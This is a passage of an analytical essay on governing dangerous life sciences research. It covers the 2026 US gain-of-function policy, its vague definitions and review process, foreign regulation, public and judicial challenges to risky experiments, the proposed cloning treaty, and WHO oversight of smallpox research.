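The 120 days ran out at the beginning of September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later, and the White House released it on 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Even after the release, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The temporary measure has therefore stopped some research for over a year, though no review body has judged those projects under the new rules.

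### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

In a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave three principles for the United States government's policy on high-risk life sciences research: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them. The policy divides research into four groups.

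| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited at home and abroad |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible after a review to make sure that it does not meet the definition |
| Any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or person of concern elsewhere abroad | Prohibited |
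| Other foreign research that could threaten health, safety, the economy or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to control it |

The prohibition on work in countries of concern is based on where the research happens or who does it, and has little to do with how dangerous the experiment is. It covers a harmless study of soil bacteria as well as work on influenza.

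For domestic research, the main change is that officials now start from what an experiment might lead to, whereas under the 2012 and 2024 rules they mostly started from lists of pathogens. The 2017 review was an exception because it relied on a definition. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against risky influenza experiments, welcomes the change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might come up with. He reads the prohibition as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus.

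Mirror organisms illustrate his point. Nobody has made one, so no list of known germs would include them. The policy covers them in a footnote, which counts creating a mirror organism as making a biological agent more harmful. The footnote doesn't mention mirror ribosomes, which Adamala and Zhu disagree about. Officials could still send a ribosome project for review as potentially dangerous, but they would have to decide how close it came to a living cell.

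Researchers may use federal money to design a new organism on a computer, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once they propose to make the organism. The White House will also set up a group to follow developments that combine biology and AI.

### Where the definition is vague

Most of the criticism concerns the rules' wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the language will confuse people about which studies the government will support.

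The policy prohibits research that carries a "substantial risk" of one of the seven listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could have serious consequences for society. It doesn't define a substantial risk. It does define the "potential" for an outcome, which exists when relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. A university must therefore distinguish a substantial risk from one that is merely more than trivial, without a number or a worked example for either. The project can't receive federal money if the university judges the risk substantial, but it can go to review if the university judges the risk only more than trivial.

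The cut-off for unlikely outcomes creates a bigger problem. If a study had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic, and experts called this highly unlikely, nobody would have to send the study for review, however many people the virus might kill. But a study could lose its funding if it would probably cause trade losses for an important farm product or a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, because the policy gives both as examples of serious consequences. These priorities are wrong for species-endangering research, because even a small chance of killing millions can be worse than a likely and expensive crop failure.

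The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has a different objection, reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It says that the policy defines categories of research broadly, and that losing this research would weaken the country's response to infectious disease and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in facilities and training than prohibit research that might help to "detect, prevent, and treat illness". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears among infectious disease specialists.

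Supporters can reply that the policy expressly allows developing essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons. It also instructs officials, in a footnote, to weigh a study's contribution to such countermeasures against its possible harm. Segal's alternative is reasonable for tuberculosis, because the danger that remains under good containment is fairly familiar. It is less convincing for an influenza virus that spreads well among people, because one mistake by a well-trained worker could start an outbreak. Better facilities would also not prevent someone else from misusing a published result.

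But the footnote makes the policy harder to apply. The authors say that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. If officials must weigh a study's benefits to decide whether it is prohibited, the prohibition is not absolute. A vaccine researcher can't tell from the definition alone whether it covers her experiment.

### The review body and the penalties

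Before applying for a federal grant, the scientist must decide whether her project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm her answer in writing. If the project might be, she and a committee at her institution do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering the grant, the scientist and the committee then write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.

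The plan must set out changes to the experiment and safeguards that will prevent any dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy's definition, it is not a plan for allowing even *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, yet research in that category may receive money after review. The agencies will have to resolve this contradiction before a university can know what to write.

The assessment and plan go to a single review body for the whole government, which has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency considering the grant. The body's members are to be officials and specialists in fields ranging from microbiology and biosafety to ethics, law enforcement and national security. They must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report on its recommendations every year, leaving out security and business secrets.

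The reviewers are officially an "independent third-party review body". They are independent of the university that wants the grant, which is an improvement on letting the university decide. They are less clearly independent of the government, since the funding agencies set up the body, officials sit on it, and its recommendation informs the agency's decision. If an agency wants to fund a project for military reasons, the reviewers may have trouble resisting.

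Each year it may check up to 25 percent of the declarations in which scientists deny that their work is potentially dangerous, although the policy doesn't set a minimum. This power addresses the main weakness of the 2017 system, under which a project never reached the reviewers if the funder failed to flag it.

Agency heads can ask for a faster review, usually within 30 days, if research is needed in a declared health or farming emergency or is critical to national security. They may do so only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. Reviewers are supposed to examine this as one of their main tasks, so an agency head who asks for a faster review has to assume part of its conclusion. The wording also leaves unclear whether emergency research could proceed if it met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

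Scientists must keep checking their work after receiving funding. If an experiment may have become prohibited, they must stop immediately and tell the university and the funder within 24 hours. The tenth point of the Nuremberg Code contains a similar duty to stop, but here a dangerous result triggers the duty, so it can protect people outside the laboratory.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. A university can also be held responsible for its scientists' violations. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that false declarations could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deceiving it. Universities must examine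 all their life sciences research, including work that nobody has thought risky.

These penalties give people a reason to report, which the voluntary arrangements did not. Because the definition is vague, they also give a university a reason to abandon any project that might fall under it, since the university could lose its grants for wrongly calling a study safe but faces no penalty for wrongly calling one dangerous. Patients who might have benefited from an abandoned project will not know what they missed. Clear examples in the guidance would reduce this problem more than lighter penalties would.

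### Research without federal money

In 2022 scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested it in mice. NIH officials said they should have heard about the work beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to ask NIH.

The 2026 policy closes only part of this gap. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must now look for dangerous gain-of-function research that other funders support and report it to its main federal funder every year, but it doesn't have to stop the research. The government may treat the reports as confidential business information, so people living near the laboratory may not learn of them. A company or institute with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing could count against it if it later applies for federal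 money.

The first footnote acknowledges the gap and says that stopping all such research by American organisations will require further legislation. A working group is to consider how to deal with private funding. Until Congress acts, a privately funded laboratory can lawfully do some of the research that the government considers too dangerous to support anywhere, though it must still obey other laws, such as those on possessing listed pathogens.

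The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board and bar agencies from funding high-risk life sciences research without its approval. The July 2026 policy relies instead on a board that the agencies create themselves. The bill would give reviewers more power than the policy does, and a future president could not abolish the independent board by signing an order. But like the policy, the bill mainly covers federal funding, so it would not by itself stop a company from funding such research with its own money.

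European rules cover more laboratories. In Britain, anyone who wants to do genetic modification work in the two highest risk classes needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, whoever funds the work. European Union law also requires laboratories to get a national authority's consent before starting such work. A university in London could not avoid the regulator by using its own funds, as Boston University avoided NIH.

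European regulators, however, mainly assess what harm the organism could do to people and the environment and whether the laboratory can contain it. They generally don't have to decide whether the experiment is worth doing, or whether safer research would protect the public just as well. Fouchier's laboratory worked under Dutch rules of this kind. The United States has tried harder to judge the value of dangerous experiments, but only when the government pays for them.

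China also regulates the research itself. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, classes biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. As written, the law also covers private research. However, people outside China can do little to check how officials apply the categories, and even a law that covers everyone does little good if the regulator approves whatever the state wants.

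### The deadlines of autumn 2026

The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes that includes an NIH notice of 16 November, still shows the gain-of-function guidance as expected. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees, which will have little to work from if the guidance is late.

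NIH made more progress on related rules, issuing guidance on 13 November on synthetic DNA, the made-to-order genetic material that laboratories buy. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy it only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. Screening is meant to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might misuse them, a risk that would remain even if the government stopped funding ferret experiments.

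In August NIH had also proposed a new biosafety policy. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the policy would replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s. Those guidelines cover engineered genetic material, but the new policy would cover all biohazards and relax the requirements for low-risk work. It would also strengthen universities' biosafety committees and make their work more consistent with that of institutional review boards. This could help close a gap left by ethics review, since biosafety committees can consider whether an escape could endanger people outside a study.

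The public comment period closed on 19 October, and the proposal was still a draft in mid-November. Under the existing guidelines, laboratories must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and immediately if a spill in a high-containment laboratory may have exposed someone. NIH may release the reports to the public in full, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. If the final rules extend this to all biohazards, the reports could give risk assessors some of the accident data they have lacked.

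### Necessity and proportionality

The 2017 review included a "same question" test, which Evans rightly thought too permissive. The 2026 policy has no equivalent. Research it prohibits outright doesn't need a test of necessity, but the policy still allows funding for potentially dangerous research without requiring a comparison with safer ways of protecting public health.

The rules require scientists to modify an experiment so that it won't produce a prohibited result. A team that planned to work with a live virus might have to use a weakened one. This makes the chosen experiment safer but doesn't involve comparing it with other experiments. The rules are therefore stricter than before about which results are allowed, but less strict about whether an experiment is necessary.

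The policy is proportionate in some cases. Given Gryphon's findings on transmissibility and the doubts about the benefits, a funder can reasonably refuse all experiments meant to make bird flu spread among people, without calculating the odds for each one. The prohibition also protects people who never had a chance to refuse the risk.

That reasoning doesn't apply to everything the definition could include. Making a strain of tuberculosis resistant to one drug in a secure laboratory may be worth the risk if it helps doctors treat patients who already have resistant infections. Putting this work in the same category as a new pandemic virus doesn't establish that the danger is out of proportion to the benefit in both cases. The 2014 pause, which covered only three kinds of virus and allowed exceptions for useful work, matched the restriction to the risk better.

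The review body must still write its own criteria, and it could fix some of these problems without a new order or law. It could ask every applicant whether safer research would protect the public equally well, publish examples of tuberculosis and influenza projects that do and don't need review, and require review of research that is unlikely to produce a dangerous result but could kill millions if it did. These changes would not guarantee the people at risk a place in the review. Universities may invite members of the local community onto their committees but don't have to, and the government-wide body must include experts in ethics and public health but doesn't have to include anyone who represents the public.

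## Should the public decide, and how could it?

The July 2026 policy set up a federal review body that does not have to include anyone who represents the public, although the public would suffer most if a dangerous virus escaped. Many supporters of democracy would object, citing the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in any decision that may affect their important interests.

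The principle gives everyone who may be affected by a decision a say in it, but not a veto. If it covered only the people actually harmed, nobody would know whom to consult until it was too late. Research on a virus that could cause a pandemic may affect practically everyone alive, including patients it might save.

One argument for letting the public decide is fairness, since scientists and funders get the credit for a successful experiment while everybody shares the danger. Another is that the decision depends partly on values. A virologist may be the best person to estimate the chance that a virus will escape, but has no special knowledge of how small that chance must be for a better vaccine to justify the risk.

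### Why a majority can't consent for everyone

The Nuremberg Code requires each subject's own consent, which a majority vote can't supply. If 60 percent of a city's voters approve a laboratory, the other 40 percent have not agreed to the danger, and neither have the children who live there. The contractualist test of what each person could reasonably reject doesn't supply consent either, because nobody has actually agreed to anything.

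A vote can give the decision to someone outside the laboratory who is accountable to the people at risk. Voters or their representatives can demand reasons, attach conditions and withdraw permission if the danger turns out to be greater than they thought. Withdrawing permission is a collective version of a research subject's right to end an experiment, though it's useless once a virus has escaped.

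Majority approval should not replace the necessity and proportionality conditions. Even a volunteer can't waive these conditions for himself, so a majority shouldn't be able to waive them for people who voted no.

### The Cambridge review board

The best precedent for a public decision comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing audiences. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two strictest of four containment levels. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to stop.

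The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. His letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) explained why he had rejected two common ways of choosing its members. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would split into camps that competed for the neutral members. For a board of scientists, he thought it would be hard to find members without a fixed opinion, since scientists had started the dispute, and some people worried about letting scientists control experiments they had an interest in. He therefore chose residents "from different walks of life".

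The members included a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a public health nurse, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience in biological research. But the city's health commissioner chaired the board, and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board was not a random sample of the public.

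Sullivan asked the board whether research at the third level of containment might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants with his approval, ask for laboratory plans, and obtain reports from the universities' biosafety committees. It met twice a week for four months and ran its hearings like a trial, with its members listening to both sides as a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

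In January 1977 the board unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council enacted almost all of its recommendations the next month. Cambridge's rules required safety training for staff and required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine. The library's online exhibition *Engineering the Genes* calls the legislation the first American law on recombinant DNA research. A second citizens' group then took over supervision. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl 1977) reports that three members of the original board advised the new group to carry out a broad review.

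The process was fairly quick, holding up the research for about seven months, compared with three years for the federal funding pause that began in 2014. It still had drawbacks. The board extended the moratorium by three months, and Gizmodo recounts that the biologist Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory from Harvard to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy.

Scientists on both sides respected the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

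However, the board considered only whether the research was safe enough for Cambridge. It did not consider the danger to the rest of the world, or whether a less dangerous project would do as much good. Cambridge Day also notes that the supporters had the more polished case and that the existing data favoured them. The board showed that lay people can master a technical dispute and approve research with conditions, but it did not have to refuse an experiment that eminent scientists wanted to do.

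### What people think before and after they learn more

Surveys can reach a wider range of people but give them much less time to think. In *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*, MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020) surveyed 552 adults in Australia and the United States in 2017. They recruited participants from online panels to match each country's population, excluding medical researchers and law enforcement staff. Participants answered questions about dual-use research on infectious diseases, read background information and case studies, then answered the same questions again.

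At the start, 77 percent of respondents had not heard of such research. MacIntyre and colleagues report that 64 percent found it unacceptable or were unsure, but this figure combines the 28 percent who called it unacceptable with the 36 percent who were unsure. The other 36 percent found it acceptable, so supporters outnumbered opponents until people read the information.

| Answer | Before | After |
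|---|---|---|
| The research is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| Not confident that laboratories store engineered viruses securely | 35% | 52% |
| Genetically engineered organisms might threaten my health | 49% | 55% |
| High or very high risk of a laboratory accident | 29% | 42% |
| High or very high risk of bioterrorism | 34% | 44% |

Most of the new opponents had been unsure at first. Of the 198 people who began unsure, 73 came to oppose the research, 19 came to support it, and the rest stayed unsure. About two thirds of all participants gave the same answer on acceptability both times.

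This doesn't show that informed people oppose the research. The reading material covered controversies in biosecurity, and no comparison group read a different selection, such as one with more about vaccines. Better-educated participants also rated the risks lower after reading it. Participants couldn't question witnesses or hear replies, as the Cambridge board could. The survey also predates COVID-19, which may have changed many people's opinions.

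A citizens' assembly combines some advantages of a survey and a board. Organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence for several days or weeks before making recommendations. Choosing members by lot would avoid Cambridge's reliance on one official to pick them. But whoever chooses the witnesses and briefing material still has a lot of influence, so both sides should help choose them.

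### Taking the question to court

People who are not on a board can try to sue. In 1958 Linus Pauling and others, including some who lived in the Marshall Islands, asked a federal court in Washington to stop American nuclear tests, arguing that fallout would injure them, the rest of the world and unborn generations.

In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to stop the tests. He found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the possible harm outweighed the tests' value to national defence. This was a kind of proportionality test, but it placed the burden of proof on the people at risk. He also held that the Constitution did not protect foreigners living abroad, and that only governments, through diplomacy, could raise violations of the United Nations Charter. The Marshallese had already complained to the UN's Trusteeship Council,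 which rejected their complaint in 1956.

On appeal in the D.C. Circuit, in *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the plaintiffs lost because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a specific injury to the person who sues. The judges objected that the 39 plaintiffs had set themselves up as protesters "on behalf of all mankind" against a danger they shared with people generally. This is a serious obstacle to challenging species-endangering research, because a person may be unable to sue over an experiment that threatens everybody. Judges have continued to rely on the decision. The legal database Syfert lists a 2015 citation by a federal court in California, in a case that the Marshall Islands brought against the United States.

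Pauling tried again with a larger group. This time the plaintiffs suggested, as an alternative, that the court make its order take effect only if the Soviet Supreme Court issued a similar one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Linus C. Pauling v. Robert S. McNamara* (1963), Judge Warren Burger answered that such decisions were "reviewable only by the electorate, not by the courts". He reasoned that voters can remove politicians who choose badly but not federal judges. Judge David Bazelon dissented. He thought the new test ban treaty had made the case premature and that the majority had limited the courts' power more than necessary.

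Burger's argument works for American voters who know what their government is doing, but not for most of the people in the first appeal, because 31 of the 39 were not American citizens.

The suits against the Large Hadron Collider failed for similar reasons. A Swiss court dismissed one in 2008 because treaties protect CERN, which runs the collider, from legal action. In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US government, arguing that it should have studied the environmental effects before helping to build the machine. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), the government replied that it had paid less than 10 percent of the construction cost and had no vote in CERN's council. According to Tan, an editor at a Michigan law review, it also argued that Sancho had no injury particular to him, since an accident in Europe could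 reach him only by destroying the whole world.

The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate concerned more people than just physicists. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It found only a "speculative fear of future harm" and pointed out that an order against the US government would not stop CERN.

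German judges relied more openly on experts. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) turned away a woman's complaint because she had not supported it well enough. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court added that scientists overwhelmingly believed the experiments posed no danger. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that German judges later ruled a hazard impossible in view of CERN's own safety reports. The plaintiffs' physics may well have been poor, but a court that accepts the experimenter's report as settling the matter can't act as an independent check on it.

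People who live near a laboratory can get further in court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) summarises a suit, decided on its merits, over a high-containment laboratory in Livermore, California. The government still won, because the judges found that it had taken the required "hard look" at the danger of terrorism. Such a suit can make officials examine a risk, but the judges don't decide whether the risk is worth taking.

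### Two proposals for judging extreme risks

The legal scholar Eric Johnson thinks judges should be more willing to hear suits over risky experiments. In *The Black Hole Case*, he argues that if judges always find a reason to dismiss these suits, nobody outside a scientific field can challenge its members' judgment about the safety of their own experiments. He thinks an American court could have heard a case against CERN itself, because CERN relied on a laboratory in Illinois to process some of its data.

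Such a court would have trouble with its usual methods. To decide whether to halt the collider before a full trial, a judge would compare the hardships to each side and ask whether the plaintiffs had raised serious questions. The possible loss of the planet easily outweighs a delay to physics, but the judge can't tell whether the plaintiffs' questions about the physics are serious. Experts can't settle the matter either, since their careers or fears may influence them. American judges often ask whether a theory is testable and generally accepted. But the only way to confirm the plaintiffs' theory would be to destroy the Earth, and the scientists who accept CERN's theory include those whose judgment is in dispute.

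Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine how likely the scientists are to be wrong, by considering four things:

- whether the underlying theory is new or unsettled
- whether the particular calculations and data may contain mistakes
- whether groupthink or an organisation's culture may have hidden a danger
- whether ambition or money may have influenced the assessment

He points out that investigators of the space shuttle *Columbia* accident blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. He also cites a 1946 case in which a railway company sued to stop mining that might have caused a landslide onto its trains. The appeal judges ruled for the railway although a fatal accident was unlikely, because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

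Johnson's questions would give a judge good reasons to doubt Fouchier's estimate of less than one escape in 33 billion years. Fouchier had a stake in the research, and his calculation multiplied several disputed factors. But almost every ambitious experiment involves new ideas and people who want it to succeed. Johnson doesn't want frivolous objectors to be able to stop any science that judges find hard to understand, but he doesn't say how much doubt should be enough to stop an experiment. He remained undecided about the collider.

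Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, used cost-benefit analysis in 2004 to consider whether Congress or a regulator should shut down the earlier collider at Brookhaven. As Johnson recounts, Posner estimated ten years of benefits at $2.1 billion and costs at $1.7 billion. He also assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year and valued that loss at $500 trillion after discounting, which adds an expected loss of $500 million over ten years. On these estimates, the collider's total costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

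Johnson shows that small changes to Posner's assumptions reverse this result. Posner admitted that he had chosen the yearly benefit of $250 million arbitrarily, and he valued each life at $50,000. If the benefit is $350 million and each life is valued at $35,000, the collider's benefits exceed its costs by $1.1 billion. At $5 million per life, a figure economists had derived from the wages for dangerous jobs, the expected loss would be about $30 billion before discounting, without counting any future lives.

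Posner's method at least requires a regulator to state these assumptions openly. But physics cannot determine what a life is worth or how much a discovery matters, and the public's claim to a say is strongest on those questions.

### Ignorance, secrecy and politics

The survey suggests that most people know nothing about virology. That's a good reason not to settle the matter by opinion poll or snap referendum, but a much weaker reason to reject a panel that hears 75 hours of testimony. Lay members can ask most of Johnson's questions, such as who would benefit if the research went ahead and whether anyone independent has checked the calculations. They still need specialists to estimate the risk, and a panel that hears only one group of specialists will probably repeat that group's mistakes.

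Secrecy is a harder problem, because someone could learn how to make a dangerous virus from a public hearing about it. But a panel usually doesn't need to know the method. It can judge an experiment by its purpose, the properties of the organism it might produce, the containment and any safer alternatives. If some sensitive details are essential, a few members could examine them in private after security checks, and the panel could publish its reasons without revealing those details.

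This would not work in every case, because sometimes the idea itself is dangerous. But officials have often kept far more secret than safety required. For instance, publishing the names of the American officials who approved influenza experiments in 2018 could hardly have helped anyone make a weapon. Burger's answer to Pauling also depends on openness. Voters could not properly judge Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb while the scientists' advice against it stayed secret.

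Politicians may use the process for their own purposes too. Time's *Doomsday* describes the Cambridge mayor, Alfred Vellucci, as using the dispute to badger his old enemy Harvard, and quotes his warning that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. The council took up his cause, but it sent the question to the board and accepted the board's answer. According to the Harvard Crimson, even Vellucci voted for the new law, although Time reports that the council overrode him.

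Cambridge was lucky that Sullivan wanted an unbiased board, because another official could have chosen members who would give the answer he wanted. Choosing members by lot and publishing the panel's reasons would make this harder, though elected politicians could still ignore the panel. Politics also affects decisions made without the public, since presidents and agency heads have repeatedly acted on their own to change the rules on dangerous research.

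### Foreigners and future people

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Even if all of them voted for an experiment that could start a pandemic, about 96 percent of the people at risk would have had no say. MacIntyre and colleagues raise the same objection to research that could harm people in another country who have never heard of it. A government could invite foreign members onto its panel or ask other countries to comment, but it could still ignore what they said.

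People who don't yet exist can't vote. If a catastrophe killed most of humanity, later generations would inherit the damage, so they have a strong claim to representation. The all-affected principle, like contractualism, is harder to apply to extinction, because the people who might have lived would never exist to be affected.

One practical step is to appoint an advocate for future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't block their decisions. An advocate with similar powers could require a review board to explain why a risk to later generations was justified. But the advocate could only guess what those generations would want. They would have more to lose from an extinction than anyone alive today, but they might also benefit from the research for centuries.

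Another possibility is to require a larger majority, such as two thirds, to approve research that might do permanent harm. This would make it harder for people alive today to risk the future for their own benefit. It would also make research that might prevent a catastrophe harder to approve, so the rule should take account of the danger of refusing.

None of these measures would bind scientists elsewhere. When Cambridge paused its research, Maniatis could continue in New York. If a country votes against an experiment, its scientists can likewise move to a country that allows it, and a virus that escapes there can reach the people who voted no.

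## Could an international body decide?

In 1998 the American physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone human beings. When members of Congress threatened to stop him, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project in Japan. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) cites his case to show why national bans are not enough, and proposes a treaty. The article gives Annas's fullest answer to the question of who should decide.

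### The 2002 proposal

The article is about human cloning and heritable genetic changes. Annas and his co-authors feared that parents would go from copying people to improving them, and that the improved people would become a separate species. Each group might then see the other as a threat, and one might enslave or exterminate the other.

They conclude that no scientist or corporation has the "moral warrant" to redesign humans, and that only a democratic body "representative of everyone on the planet" should decide whether to do it. A footnote names the United Nations as the only current candidate. The body need not always refuse, since cloning might save humanity if, for example, a disaster made everyone sterile.

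Until such a body decides, they want the law to forbid the activity. They argue that the burden of proof should fall on the people who propose something dangerous, and that the only way to ensure this is to outlaw the activity first, so that its supporters have to change the law before starting.

A licensing rule, like a treaty ban, makes scientists wait and give reasons. British law has such a rule for the riskiest genetic modification work. But scientists have to convince only a regulator to get a licence, whereas under a treaty ban they have to convince the governments that signed it.

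Their draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" has six articles.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Countries must act, including through criminal law, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that carry an intentional inheritable change. |
| 2 | Countries must do the same for pregnancies that begin with cloning. |
| 3 | Countries must regulate fertility clinics and other facilities that use human embryos, eggs or sperm. |
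| 4 | A conference of the member countries and a secretariat oversee the treaty. |
| 5 | No country may join while exempting itself from part of the treaty. |
| 6 | Definitions of the technical terms. |

Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Annas and colleagues called it perhaps the most difficult challenge and left the details to a fuller version of Article 4. They wanted broadly representative monitoring bodies that could publicly denounce likely violators. They also wanted two new international crimes, one for each kind of pregnancy, but doubted that the International Criminal Court could try them in the near future.

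The draft also leaves out the worldwide deliberation that the argument requires. It bans both practices but includes no procedure for requesting an exception or for a body representing everyone to consider the request. A 2002 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which the article quotes, was more specific about cloning. It recommended a ban, a scientific review within five years, and reconsideration only if cloning looked safe and effective and a broad national dialogue suggested reopening the ban.

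### From altering humanity to endangering it

Annas and his co-authors compare cloning with dangerous biology, writing that a scientist has no more moral warrant to redesign humans than to design a new germ that could kill large numbers of people. They take it as obvious that designing the germ would be wrong, and treat cloning as the case that needs an argument. Annas made the same argument about editing human embryos in *Scientists Should Not Edit Genomes of Human Embryos* (Boston University School of Public Health, 2015). In the same piece, he listed "species endangering experiments" among the problems that require people to think as members of one species.

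The claim about moral warrant is stronger for a virus than for cloning. A virus that spread easily among people might endanger humanity through a single accident. Cloning would endanger humanity only if the technique worked, many parents wanted it, their descendants formed a separate group, and that group and the rest of humanity turned on each other.

The case for outlawing first is weaker for virus research than for cloning, though. A ban on virus research might prevent work that would save lives, whereas a ban on cloned pregnancies disappoints a few would-be parents. Annas and his co-authors also object to cloning even when it works, but an influenza experiment can succeed without harming anyone.

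The cloning treaty's ban would also be easier to define. Articles 1 and 2 forbid starting a pregnancy, which is one identifiable act, but don't stop laboratory research. Even a ban on one act needs careful drafting. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Parliament responded with a new law two weeks later, though a higher court then reversed the ruling.

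Influenza research has no such clear line between what is permitted and what is forbidden. The 2002 approach best suits the few kinds of research that have one, such as making a mirror bacterium or handling live smallpox virus.

### What became of the cloning treaty

France and Germany asked the United Nations in August 2001 to negotiate a ban on cloning people. About 80 countries attended the first meeting in February 2002, and almost all of them supported it. But the United States would accept a treaty only if it also banned cloning embryos for research, which several countries allowed. Annas and his co-authors expected that governments would have to separate the two questions.

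In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone considering a treaty on human cloning. In March 2005 the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning. Almost all governments opposed cloning babies, but they lost the chance of a binding rule by trying to settle the disputed question of research cloning at the same time.

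There is still no confirmed case of a cloned child, but children have been born with inheritable genetic changes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison under national law, but by then the girls had already been born.

### The committee that reviews smallpox research

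One international body, a WHO committee, already reviews dangerous experiments before they happen. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, the CDC's in Atlanta and a Russian state centre in Siberia called VECTOR, may keep the live virus, which scientists call variola. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee dates from 1999 and oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections of both sites, and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

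WHO's rules for research with live smallpox virus resemble parts of the Nuremberg Code. The *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains that research must bring a public health benefit to humanity and that WHO's members must have access to the resulting drugs, vaccines and tests. The committee votes every year on all work with the live virus. *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch, lists what supports a proposal: good results with less dangerous relatives of smallpox, a need for the live virus, and requests from the US drug regulator. These grounds are close to the Code's necessity condition.

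The committee recommends whether to approve a project, and WHO decides. WHO (2022) describes a meeting in November 2021 at which the committee endorsed continuing five Russian and seven American projects. The CDC also wanted to extend a project on whether mice with transplanted human cells could stand in for people in tests of smallpox drugs. WHO had approved that project in part in 2019 and more fully in 2020. All seven members who reviewed the extension supported it, and WHO approved it in December 2021.

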